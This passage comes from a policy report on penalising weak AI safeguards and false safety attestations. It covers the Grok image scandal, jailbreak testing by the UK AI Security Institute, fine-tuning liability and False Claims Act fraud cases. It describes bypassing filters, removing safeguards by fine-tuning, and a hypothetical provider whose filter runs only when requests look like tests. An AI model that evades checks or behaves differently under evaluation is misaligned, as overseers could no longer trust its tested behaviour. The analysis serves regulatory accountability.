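CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) set the current maximum penalties at $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million per related series of violations. New amounts were due by 1 December 2026, but none are publicly known as of early December. The RootStim products sold for $20 to $40, so total sales were at most about $440,000, and the series cap is at least 39 times that. Dr. Reddy's paid a third of the $15 million series cap that applied for most of the period.

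The Consumer Advocacy and Protection Act, a bill five senators introduced in 2026, would abolish the series cap and raise the ceiling to $250,000 per violation. The Office of Senator Peter Welch cites CPSC commissioners' view that the cap is too low for companies worth billions. That is a fair complaint, but if each product counted as a violation and there were no cap, the theoretical maximum for RootStim's 11,000 bottles would be $2.75 billion. The actual amount would be left almost entirely to the discretion of the CPSC and the courts.

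### Four elements of an ordinary-means test

The packaging rules make "too easy to defeat" measurable by specifying who tries to open the package, for how long, with what, and how many may succeed. ISO 14119's definition also addresses ease of defeat, but it specifies only the tools in detail.

| Element | Child-resistant packaging | Machine guards |
|---|---|---|
| Named population | Children aged 42 to 51 months | None named, but in practice people who work around the machine |
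| Time limit | 5 minutes, then 5 more after a demonstration | None |
| Permitted tools | Hands and teeth, with banging and prying allowed | Hands, common tools and everyday objects |
| Tolerated failure rate | 15% before the demonstration, 20% overall | None |

Any of these choices can determine whether a package passes. Many ten-year-olds could open a bottle that passes, and so could a four-year-old given a hammer and an hour. If the test tolerated no failures, one unusually clever child in 200 could keep a bottle off the market. Without the demonstration, the test would show only whether children could work out the trick themselves, but in many homes they have already seen it, just as users can often look up a way past an AI filter.

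A 20% failure rate is easier to defend when the safeguard only has to delay a child until an adult notices. A press can crush a hand in a second, before anyone can step in, so a regulator would have to set a much lower failure rate for its guard, if it accepted any failures at all.

The child test also doesn't account for motive. The children have no particular reason to want the package open, and the test ends after ten minutes. A worker who is behind schedule has a reason to defeat a machine guard every day and can keep trying until something works. A ten-minute test with an indifferent panel would therefore overstate the strength of a safeguard that keeps people from something they badly want.

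A numerical test gives companies more certainty. A bottle maker can run the test before selling anything and know whether the design complies, while a machine maker has to predict what a court will consider foreseeable. But once a bottle has passed, its maker has little legal reason to make it harder for the remaining 20% of children to open.

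## Grok's image editing and the meaning of ordinary means for AI

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could get sexualised images of real people by supplying a photo and asking. They needed no other tools or expertise. Regulators in several countries reacted within weeks, but none is known to have fined xAI or its sister company X, the social media platform, over the images.

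### What xAI's rules said and what it changed

xAI's acceptable use policy already forbade pornographic depictions of real people. Grok's own instructions were much looser, according to a lawsuit that Virginia filed in November. It alleges that the published system prompt, the standing instructions xAI gave the model, told Grok to "assume good intent" and put few limits on sexual content. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that the lawsuit also accuses the companies of stripping out industry-standard safeguards and marketing a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. If that is right, xAI had a rule against these images but very little to enforce it.

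According to the lawsuit, Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users in December 2025. After an international outcry in January, non-paying users could no longer make or edit images with Grok, a change that Virginia says "simply made that generation profitable". By mid-January, X had announced that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

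Virginia alleges that X's January statements were misleading because users could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. The UK regulator Ofcom described the measures as covering the Grok account on X. The exact wording will matter, because a statement limited to that account could be true and still mislead people who assumed it covered Grok everywhere. Reuters also found Grok still producing sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

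The company says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. That is a reasonable answer about users who traded prompts for getting around Grok's limits, but not about users who simply asked Grok for an edit. Virginia alleges that the company was slow to respond to the traded prompts too.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. A company with those numbers would struggle to show that it took due care.

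### What the regulators have done

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it and remove it swiftly. These duties apply to services where users share content with each other. In February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Ofcom can therefore pursue X over the spread of the images, but not xAI, the provider that built the tool.

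Ofcom also announced that its researchers would test X and Grok in February and March through accounts and devices it controlled. This is a sensible way to look for bypass by ordinary means, since the testers start with roughly what a customer has.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. By then X had fixed a separate fault that let unverified accounts reach some pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, and Ofcom has yet to issue a provisional notice of contravention. X has a right to reply to that notice before any fine, so a final decision this year is unlikely. Ofcom had previously fined an AI "nudification" site, but for lacking robust age checks.

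The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists two duties under examination. X had to assess and reduce the systemic risks of adding Grok to the platform, and to send the Commission a special risk report before launching any Grok function with a critical impact on those risks. The second duty should be easier to enforce, because the Commission knows whether it received a report.

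Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X may have had an innocent reason for omitting image editing, since the feature reached all users only in December 2025, but Grok had been part of X for much longer. These reports are close to attestations because X told a regulator that it had the risk under control and chose which parts of its service to include.

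In early December Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as undecided. The Commission had ordered X to keep its Grok documents until the end of 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X*, and will presumably have to extend that order. X was fined €120 million under the same law earlier, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X*, but that fine came from an investigation that began in 2023 and did not concern these images.

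| Enforcer | Law | Maximum penalty | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Narrowed the investigation, October 2026 |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Investigation open since January 2026 |
| Virginia | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | $2,500 per wilful violation | Sued, November 2026 |

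The 6% ceiling appears in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns an unrelated case over scam advertisements.

Oregon sued on the same day as Virginia and made similar requests. In California, Bonta opened an investigation of xAI in January and sent it a cease-and-desist letter, but no penalty from his office over the images is publicly known. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law, like his later one against OpenAI, would have the same penalty ceiling as Virginia's.

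If a court counted all 23,000 images as violations, Virginia's maximum penalty would be $57.5 million. A court probably won't, because the 23,000 is a worldwide count and Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards.

### The EU's new wording

The AI Act's December ban on AI systems that make such images contains the closest legal wording yet to "ordinary means". Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the text. A provider breaks the ban if the images are the system's intended purpose. A general-purpose tool like Grok can also fall under it, but only if two conditions hold:

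- The system's design makes the images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification".
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" them, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Grok would probably have met both conditions in early January. The ban came too late to cover those images, but it applies to whatever Grok produces now, and a violation falls into the Act's highest tier of fines.

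"Reproducible" protects a provider from a penalty over a result nobody can repeat. "Significant technical modification" is harder to apply. An expert who spends a week writing a prompt that gets past a filter has not modified anything, so on a literal reading the first condition would not distinguish between that expert and a teenager who typed one sentence. The provider would then have to rely on the second condition and show that its safeguards were adequate. The Commission could clarify this in its guidelines on the ban, which are open for consultation until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

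### Which means are ordinary

A penalty for safeguards that fail against ordinary means would need to separate easy methods from hard ones. One possible division is below.

| Means | Who can use it | Ordinary? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Any user | Yes |
| Standard setting | Any user | Yes |
| Copying a bypass that somebody else published | Any user who can find it | Yes, once the provider has had time to fix it |
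| Routine fine-tuning | Software developers with some data and computing power | Yes, if the provider offers fine-tuning or lets people download the model |
| Sustained expert attack | A small number of specialists | No |

Plain requests and standard settings are easy to classify as ordinary means. A customer who selects a permissive mode from the provider's menu is using the product as sold, so "defeat" hardly describes what happens to the safeguard.

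A bypass that may take a specialist weeks to find can become an ordinary means once it is published, because copying it takes a minute. The provider should not owe a penalty on the day of publication for failing to foresee a difficult bypass, but it should owe one if the same bypass still works months later. The AI Act's duty to correct reported misuse and Virginia's complaint about traded prompts both support this approach.

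Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. Most chatbot users can't do it, but it is routine for businesses that adapt models, so whether it counts as ordinary means depends on whose abilities the law uses as the standard. It also depends on how the provider supplies the model. A provider that runs fine-tuning as a service can inspect the data and test the result, while one that publishes the model weights knowingly gives up that control.

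In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank ways to customise a model by how deeply they change it, which is useful for deciding who is responsible for the result. Prompting ranks lowest, followed by changing settings such as "temperature" (which controls how random the answers are), connecting the model to a company's own documents, fine-tuning, and finally distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The ranking doesn't reflect difficulty, so an attack made entirely of text would rank lowest even if it took an expert to write.

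### Measuring a safeguard in hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures a safeguard's strength by the expert time needed to get past it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two models released six months apart. The institute's testers looked for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that works across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biological weapons. They needed about 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

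Hours of effort are a better measure of ordinary means than the depth of the modification. A legislature could require a safeguard to withstand, say, 20 hours of work by testers with a stated level of skill, and a provider could check this before release. The number would need regular review, because testers improve and get better tools, including AI models that can do some of the searching.

The measure depends heavily on who the testers are and what access they have, so two laboratories could get very different results for the same model. A strong result for biology is also no evidence that image editing is safe, since a provider may put most of its effort into the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers and leave an image editor that anyone can misuse in ten seconds.

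### Who answers after a modification

If a model causes harm after a customer alters it, the provider will blame the customer. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for US states, would make that defence difficult. The bill covers damages for people who were harmed and creates no civil penalty, but it has the most detailed rule on customer alterations.

The bill treats a model's developer as its manufacturer unless someone else made a "substantial alteration". The definition excludes routine fine-tuning, prompt engineering and ordinary prompt configuration. To qualify, an alteration must change the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. It must also be the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to assign responsibility. If the developer proves that an alteration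 qualifies, the person who made it becomes the manufacturer for that harm.

The definition also excludes any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". If a developer publishes a model's weights and a stranger removes the pathogen filter by fine-tuning, the developer would remain the manufacturer. People have removed similar safeguards from many downloadable models, so the developer could hardly call it unforeseeable.

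Developers of open models could fairly object that they would be liable for what strangers do without their supervision. Some might stop publishing models that researchers find useful. The bill partly protects them by making a manufacturer liable only if its model was defective. Courts would consider, among other things, whether the model's safeguards were "reasonably robust against foreseeable circumvention", including removal through fine-tuning. A downloadable model may not meet that standard. The bill also lets a victim recover full damages from anyone in the chain, including the stranger, whose conduct was a proximate cause.

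The EU's rule for general-purpose models starts from the amount of computing. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^25, which is more than three times the Act's own threshold for systemic risk. Removing a safeguard by fine-tuning takes a minute fraction of that, so the person who did it would not become a provider under this test. (For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 25 of the Act looks instead at whether someone substantially modified the system or changed its purpose.)

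A threshold based on computing is a poor guide to danger, because some of the most dangerous changes take very little computing. It is easy to apply, though, and spares small businesses a great deal of paperwork. Hacker and Holweg propose combining the threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured review of whether the change introduces or increases a risk. Under their test, whoever removed the pathogen filter should become a provider, however little computing the removal took.

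Their argument about the original provider is less convincing here. They argue that it generally should not be responsible for risks that arise solely from how a customer uses the model, unless, for example, it failed to warn about known limitations. They would keep a copy of the original model for comparison, and if that copy behaves well under standard tests, the customer is probably at fault. But a model whose safeguards disappear after an afternoon of routine fine-tuning will also behave well before the fine-tuning. A law on weak safeguards would have to require tests of how the model behaves after foreseeable modifications as well. It could hold the customer responsible for removing the safeguard and the provider responsible for making it so easy to remove.

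### The objection that no safeguard is perfect

The AI Security Institute's results suggest that somebody will eventually get past any safeguard, so providers can fairly object to a penalty for every successful bypass. Careful and careless providers would both owe it, so neither would have much reason to improve. Such a penalty would also discourage companies from looking for weaknesses in their own products.

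The test for child-resistant packaging avoids this problem by tolerating a stated failure rate, and an AI rule could do the same. But the packaging rate of 20% would be far too high for a chatbot because so many people use one. If one in a thousand of Grok's estimated 83.5 million monthly users made one forbidden request a month, there would be 83,500 such requests each month.

| Tolerated failure rate | Forbidden images per month |
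|---|---|
| 20% | 16,700 |
| 1% | 835 |
| 0.1% | About 84 |

Even the last figure is hard to accept if the images show children. A tolerated rate would therefore have to determine only when the provider owes a civil penalty. It should not make any image lawful or prevent the person in it from suing.

The rate also has to account for repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The packaging test counts the children who open the package, however many tries they take. An AI test should likewise count the people who succeed within a fixed time, because a safeguard with a low failure rate per request can still fail for anyone who keeps trying for a few hours.

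To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts with no failures. Software can send that many plain requests in a day, but 3,000 sustained expert attacks would be infeasible. A numerical limit therefore best suits plain requests and standard settings, where a provider also has the least excuse for failing.

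## False safety certificates for rocket parts and gene sequencers

A company that lies to the US government about the safety of a product can owe several times what the government lost. The False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 after suppliers cheated the Union army, imposes triple damages plus a civil penalty for each false bill, and it rewards people who report the fraud. The government recovered $6.8 billion under the Act in fiscal year 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Many of the cases are about medical bills, but the law firm also lists two asphalt companies that agreed in February to pay $30 million over road projects in Ohio. The Justice Department alleged that they skipped required tests and submitted data copied from earlier ones. An AI provider could likewise skip a required safety evaluation and submit results copied from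 an earlier one.

### What counts as a false claim

Under the U.S. Code's *False claims*, a "claim" is a request for government money, including a bill to a federal agency or to a contractor or grant recipient that will pay it with federal funds. A company breaks the law if it knowingly submits a false claim, causes someone else to submit one, or makes a false statement that is material to one. A false safety certificate therefore breaks this law only if someone also requests government money.

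A statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence payment or is capable of doing so. The Supreme Court made this test harder to meet in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). It said that if the government keeps paying in full after learning that a supplier has broken a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An AI provider could use this defence if an agency kept paying for a model after learning that users could easily get past its filter. The defence would not help a provider that had secretly rigged the filter.

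"Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government does not have to prove that anyone specifically intended to defraud it. This standard is still more forgiving than the due-care standard for consumer products, under which a careless company can be liable. The executive in the earlier example, who vouched for a pathogen filter without asking for the test results, was probably reckless, because "screens every request" is a definite statement.

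A company also cannot rely on a reading of its duties that its lawyers thought of later. In *U.S. ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that whether a company knowingly submitted a false claim depends on what it believed at the time.

### What a rigged filter could cost

Suppose a provider sells a federal agency access to a model for $500,000 a month and certifies that its pathogen filter screens every request, but the filter runs only on requests that look like a test. The agency pays 24 monthly invoices, or $12 million in all, before it finds out. PolicyRisk, a policy website, puts the penalty at about $14,308 to $28,619 per false claim after the 2025 inflation adjustment. In the table, each invoice counts as one claim.

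| What the agency lost | Triple damages | Penalties for 24 invoices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0.34–0.69 million | $0.34–0.69 million |
| $2 million of the value | $6 million | $0.34–0.69 million | $6.34–6.69 million |
| The whole price | $36 million | $0.34–0.69 million | $36.34–36.69 million |

Most of the money depends on how a court values the missing safeguard. The provider will argue that the agency lost nothing because the model wrote its reports just as well without a working filter. The government will reply that it would never have bought the model had it known the filter didn't work. Even if the provider wins that argument, it owes the penalties, which have both a minimum and a maximum, while those in SB 53 and the AI Act have only a maximum.

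The court may award double instead of triple damages if the provider cooperates fully and tells the government everything it knows within 30 days of learning about the violation. The provider must come forward before any case has started and before it knows of an investigation. In the middle row, the reduction would save it $2 million.

The provider's liability also depends on how many bills it sends. If it had billed separately for 10,000 jobs at $1,200 each, the agency would have paid the same $12 million, but the penalties alone would be between $143 million and $286 million. A court might well reduce such a sum as an unconstitutionally excessive fine, but few companies would want to rely on that, which gives the government a strong position in settlement talks.

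### Rewards for whistleblowers

A private person can sue under the Act on the government's behalf. The whistleblower files the complaint in secret and gives the government the evidence. The government then has 60 days, which a court can extend, to decide whether to take over the case. If it does, the whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. If the government declines and the whistleblower wins, the share is 25% to 30%. In the middle row of the table, the whistleblower would receive roughly $1.0 million to $1.7 million with the government's help, and $1.6 million to $2.0 million without it.

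Whistleblowers filed nearly 1,300 suits in fiscal 2025. More than 45% of whistleblower suits since fiscal 2024 have come from "data miners", who look for suspicious patterns in public data and need not have worked for the company. The Justice Department has encouraged prosecutors to dismiss more whistleblower suits, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026).

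Defendants also argue that the Constitution bars private people from suing on the government's behalf. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) traces the argument to a dissent by Justice Clarence Thomas and notes that two other justices took it up. A federal judge in Florida accepted the argument, but most judges have not. The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Florida, has since upheld the whistleblower provisions, though Law360's *11th Circ. Ruling Won't Prevent Qui Tam Constitutional Tests* expects the challenges to continue. If the Supreme Court struck the provisions down, the government could still bring its own cases, but insiders would have much less reason to help it.

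### Nineteen years of altered test results

Sapa Profiles, an Oregon company later renamed Hydro Extrusion Portland, made aluminium parts by extrusion, which forces metal through a shaped opening. Its customers needed to know how strong the metal was, so its laboratory ran tensile tests, which measure the force needed to stretch a sample until it tears. Employees falsified the results for 19 years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results* describes how they did it.

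From about 1996 to 2006, a plant manager led a scheme to change failing test results by hand thousands of times. Staff typed the false results onto certificates and sent them to customers. From about 2002 until September 2015, the laboratory supervisor, Dennis Balius, led a second scheme to alter results in the company's computers. He also told employees to run the testing machine too fast or to cut samples in ways that violated the testing standards.

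An investigator can expose an altered number by finding the original result. A badly run test is harder to detect because the number on the certificate is the one the machine measured. An AI provider could likewise change a model's score on a safety evaluation, or it could report the actual score from an evaluation run with stricter filters than its customers get. An attestation that gives only the score would hide the stricter filters, so it should also describe the evaluation settings.

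The employees wanted to hide the uneven quality of the metal and avoid scrapping it. Their bonuses also depended partly on how much the plant produced. Balius pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a three-year prison sentence.

### The two lost satellites

Some of the aluminium went into rockets. On NASA's Taurus XL, a two-part shell called a fairing protected the satellite as it rose through the atmosphere. An explosive charge was supposed to break a joint containing Sapa's aluminium so that the fairing would open and fall away. The fairing failed to open on the launches of the Orbiting Carbon Observatory in 2009 and the Glory satellite in 2011, and both missions were lost.

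NASA reported that the first inquiry into the Glory launch had no physical evidence, so the investigators worked from telemetry, simulations and tests of similar hardware. They did not find the root cause. After several more years of work, NASA concluded that Sapa's faulty material had caused both failures, and put the loss at more than $700 million. The agency explained that it cannot retest every component, so it requires and pays suppliers to test and certify some of them.

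Sapa admitted falsifying the certificates but disputes that its metal caused the failures. The settlement, announced in April 2019, did not decide the question.

The Justice Department called the settlement a $46 million penalty, but most of the money was compensation.

| Payment | Type | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution to NASA, the Missile Defense Agency and commercial customers | Criminal | $34.1 million |
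| Forfeited gains | Criminal | $1.8 million |
| Additional payment to NASA | Civil | $6 million |
| Additional payment to the Missile Defense Agency | Civil | $5 million |
| Total | | $46.9 million |

Sapa settled the civil case under the False Claims Act for $34.6 million. It received a $23.6 million credit for the restitution, so the civil case added only $11 million to what it paid.

The total was less than 7% of NASA's loss, and some of it went to other customers. Morris (2019), in *Fortune*, called it "little more than a slap on the wrist" compared with that loss. But to recover the loss in court, the government would have had to prove that the metal caused two failures for which its first investigators had found no root cause, and persuade the court that a supplier of aluminium parts should pay for a whole satellite. The costs that were easier to prove were much smaller, at about $15.3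 million to replace joints in missiles and $9 million for NASA's investigation and related work. The civil settlement was about 1.4 times the sum of these costs. Triple damages would have been $72.9 million.

NASA also suspended Sapa from contracting in September 2015 and proposed to exclude it from contracts across the government. Morris thought this would have happened anyway, given how long the fraud had lasted. For an AI provider with large defence contracts, exclusion could easily cost more than the settlement.

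Sapa sold the aluminium to contractors, not directly to NASA. The contractors billed the government, and Sapa was liable for causing their false claims. Similar frauds have occurred elsewhere in the defence supply chain. Bradken, which made steel parts for Navy ships, paid about $10.9 million over allegations that an employee had falsified test results, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. Pays $10.8 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

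### Gene sequencers that nobody had to hack

Illumina makes machines that read DNA. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $9.8 million over the cybersecurity of sequencers it had sold to federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023. Dunn, Florence and colleagues describe this as apparently the first such settlement with a maker of medical devices (*DOJ Settlement With Medical Technology Company Signals Expanding Cybersecurity FCA Risk*, 2025).

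The government alleged that Illumina had falsely told buyers that its software met cybersecurity standards, including some set by ISO and the US standards agency, NIST. It also alleged that Illumina knowingly neglected security in designing the software and lacked an adequate programme to find and fix weaknesses. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the claims were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred". The agencies had paid for secure machines, so on this theory the bills were false as soon as Illumina sent them. Illumina denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

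The absence of a breach should still affect the amount. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that it affects whether the government can prove any damages and how a court would calculate them. Illumina's total payment was about 2.3 times the $4.3 million in restitution it included.

The case began with a complaint filed in September 2023 by Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director who had managed products already on the market. It contains details that an outsider could hardly have known. Customers kept getting locked out of the software that ran the sequencers. Lenore alleges that Illumina solved this by disabling a function that limited access, which gave every user something like an administrator's powers. A laboratory assistant could then delete patient data or alter test results. If that is right, Illumina had defeated its own safeguard, and users could get past it through normal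 use of the machine.

A third party reported the weakness in October 2021, according to the complaint, but Illumina did not recall the software until August 2022. In April 2022, its head of product security told a meeting of senior managers, including the chief operating officer, that the products were not "Secure-by-Design". Such evidence is very useful for proving knowledge because the company can no longer argue that the people in charge were unaware of the problem.

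Lenore also alleged that Illumina dismissed her for trying to stop the violations, a claim she settled separately. The Act entitles whistleblowers who suffer retaliation to reinstatement with double back pay. Her share of the main settlement was $1.9 million, about 19%, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

The government alleged that Illumina's software had security weaknesses, that the company knew it was neglecting security, and that it had misstated which standards it met. If one weakness were enough to make a bill false, software companies would have a strong objection, because all software has weaknesses and almost any bill for it could then be false. But a company that tests its product properly, fixes what it finds and describes the rest honestly should be fairly safe. Because Illumina settled, no judge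 has decided how good a security programme must be.

The Justice Department continues to bring these cases. On 3 November 2026 it announced a $13 million settlement with the aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace over cybersecurity requirements in their contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. This case also started with a whistleblower (Smoak, 2026, *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*).

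Insurers may sometimes pay part of the cost. In September a federal court ordered an insurer to cover all but the first $5 million of a contractor's $7.6 million False Claims Act settlement, according to Sidley. The policy excluded "fraudulent" acts, but the court held that the exclusion did not apply.

### Safety claims by AI providers

No False Claims Act case against an AI provider over its safety claims is publicly known as of early December 2026. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) notes that federal agencies have so far used other laws against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. The law firm expects this to change because federal spending on AI is approaching $10 billion. A case may already exist, since whistleblowers file in secret and cases can take years to become public. For example, nearly two years passed between Lenore's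 complaint and the announcement of the settlement.

The wording of the attestation would matter a lot. Lenore's complaint quotes Illumina's assurance that it "is committed to data security", which is almost impossible to disprove, because a company can be committed to security and still be bad at it. The settlement agreement leaves that assurance out and relies on the claim about standards, but that claim is also fairly loose because the agreement does not identify the standards. Sapa's certificates were much easier to disprove, because each gave a number for a particular piece of metal.

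An AI provider that attests to "robust safeguards" is in Illumina's position, whereas one that attests that its model refused 1,990 of 2,000 dangerous requests on a given date, with the same filters its customers get, is in Sapa's. SB 53 often lets providers choose the general kind of statement, but a federal buyer can require the specific kind in the contract, as NASA did when it required suppliers to test and certify parts. O'Melveny warns that federal guidance on AI is so general that whistleblowers can invent their own theories of what a company should have done. A precise attestation would reduce that risk for honest providers too.

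The evidence would probably have to come from insiders. Data miners can use public spending records to find a clinic that bills for 30 hours of therapy in a day, but those records wouldn't show a rigged filter. The engineer who rigged it would know, and colleagues who reviewed the change might too. Sapa is a partial exception, because NASA's technical investigation led to the Justice Department's involvement. But NASA investigated only after it had lost two satellites, and by then employees had been following Balius's instructions for years.

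SB 53 gives whistleblowers no share of the penalty. A share might not help much, because the penalty is capped at $1 million and 30% of that is $300,000, which may be less than an AI researcher would lose by leaving the job. Rewards work better under the False Claims Act because the recoveries can be much larger.

The Act's main limitation is that it follows government money.

| Who pays for the model | Could the Act apply to a false safety claim? |
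|---|---|
| A federal agency | Yes |
| A contractor that uses the model in federal work | Yes, if the provider knowingly causes the contractor to submit a false claim |
| A university that spends a federal grant on it | Yes, if the money is for a government programme |
| A private company spending its own money | No |
| Nobody, because the chatbot is free | No |

A provider could therefore make the same false statement to a federal agency and to 100 million private users, and owe money under the Act only for the statement to the agency. If the provider charged the agency a token $1 to use the model, triple damages based on that price would be $3.

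### A penalty for the false certificate itself

Congress dealt with a similar gap in 1990, after an investigation found that suppliers were selling substandard bolts with false strength markings and certificates. The False Claims Act does not apply when such bolts end up in a private bridge or a family car. The Fastener Quality Act bans manufacturers and distributors from knowingly misrepresenting a batch's strength or its record of conformance, whoever buys it. The government does not have to show that a bolt broke or that it paid for any of the bolts.

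eCFR's *Penalties, remedies, and sanctions* puts the civil penalty at up to $25,000 per violation, and a person who knowingly certifies a fastener in violation of the Act can go to prison for up to five years. If a bolt maker falsified 1,000 certificates and each counted as a violation, the maximum would be $25 million, even if every customer was private. Sapa made extrusions, not bolts, so its commercial customers had to rely on the restitution in the criminal case.

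The bans on false statements in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act likewise apply whether or not the government buys anything. The bolt law, however, lets the government impose a penalty after a hearing without a jury, which may be unconstitutional under Jarkesy. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act avoid this problem.

The Fastener Quality Act also makes it a crime to fail to keep the required records, with up to five years in prison if the failure is intentional and up to two if it is negligent. Without the original test result, it can be impossible to prove that a certificate is false. An AI provider that deleted its evaluation logs would create the same difficulty. A law on AI attestations should therefore require providers to keep the logs and penalise those that don't, although prison for a careless engineer would be excessive.

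## Whether fines change what companies do

A company that is deciding whether to break a rule can weigh what it would gain against the fine it expects to pay. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, turned this idea into a general theory of law enforcement. In its simplest form, a fine deters a violation if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the violation.

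The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million. If the state imposed it for one violation in ten, the expected fine would be $100,000 per violation. A provider that cared only about money would then run a safety test if skipping it saved $80,000, but not if skipping it saved $500,000. The one-in-ten rate is invented, since nobody knows how many violations of AI safety rules go unnoticed. It may be too high for SB 53, which has produced public allegations but no known penalty.

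In theory, the right fine is the harm divided by the chance of catching the violator, according to the encyclopedia entry *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell 2008). If a violation does $1 million of harm and the state catches one violator in ten, the fine should be $10 million. A company then expects to pay an average of $1 million per violation, equal to the harm, so it breaks the rule only if it gains more than others lose.

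The harm from AI is usually a risk that may never materialise. Suppose that releasing a model without a working pathogen filter adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, so with a 10% chance of detection the fine should be $1 billion. If the state waited for the disaster before fining the company, the fine would have to be at least $100 billion, which few companies could pay. Polinsky and Shavell count this as an advantage of penalising dangerous acts rather than the harm they cause. But setting the fine this way requires an estimate of the probability of disaster, and nobody can estimate that reliably for AI.

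### Fines compared with revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about $185 million a day, or $1 million every eight minutes. The table compares this revenue with several possible penalties, again using the 10% chance. Its last row uses a full year's revenue at the same rate, or $68 billion.

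| Penalty | Total | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much | Expected cost at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, once | $1 million | 8 minutes | $100,000 |
| $1 million a day for 30 days | $30 million | 4 hours | $3 million |
| $10 million a day for 30 days | $300 million | 39 hours | $30 million |
| 3% of annual turnover | $2.04 billion | 11 days | $204 million |

The daily penalties would take about 0.5% and 5.4% of the company's revenue for as long as they lasted. The 10% is probably much too low for the $10 million row, because the FRONTIER Act reserves that penalty for breaches of emergency orders, and the government would presumably be watching a model it had just restricted.

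Deterrence depends on what the company gains from the violation, so revenue is only a rough guide to it. But a large company can gain a lot by releasing a model slightly early. If a new model would raise revenue by 1% at a company of Anthropic's size, each day saved by skipping a test would bring in about $1.8 million. Even if only 15% of that were profit (Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter), the extra day would be worth about $277,000, nearly three times the expected fine under a $1 million ceiling.

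### Fines at paper mills

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that small fines mattered a great deal to American paper mills, although on this arithmetic they should hardly matter. The study followed 217 large mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so the researchers could see most violations, including those that went unpunished. They counted 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

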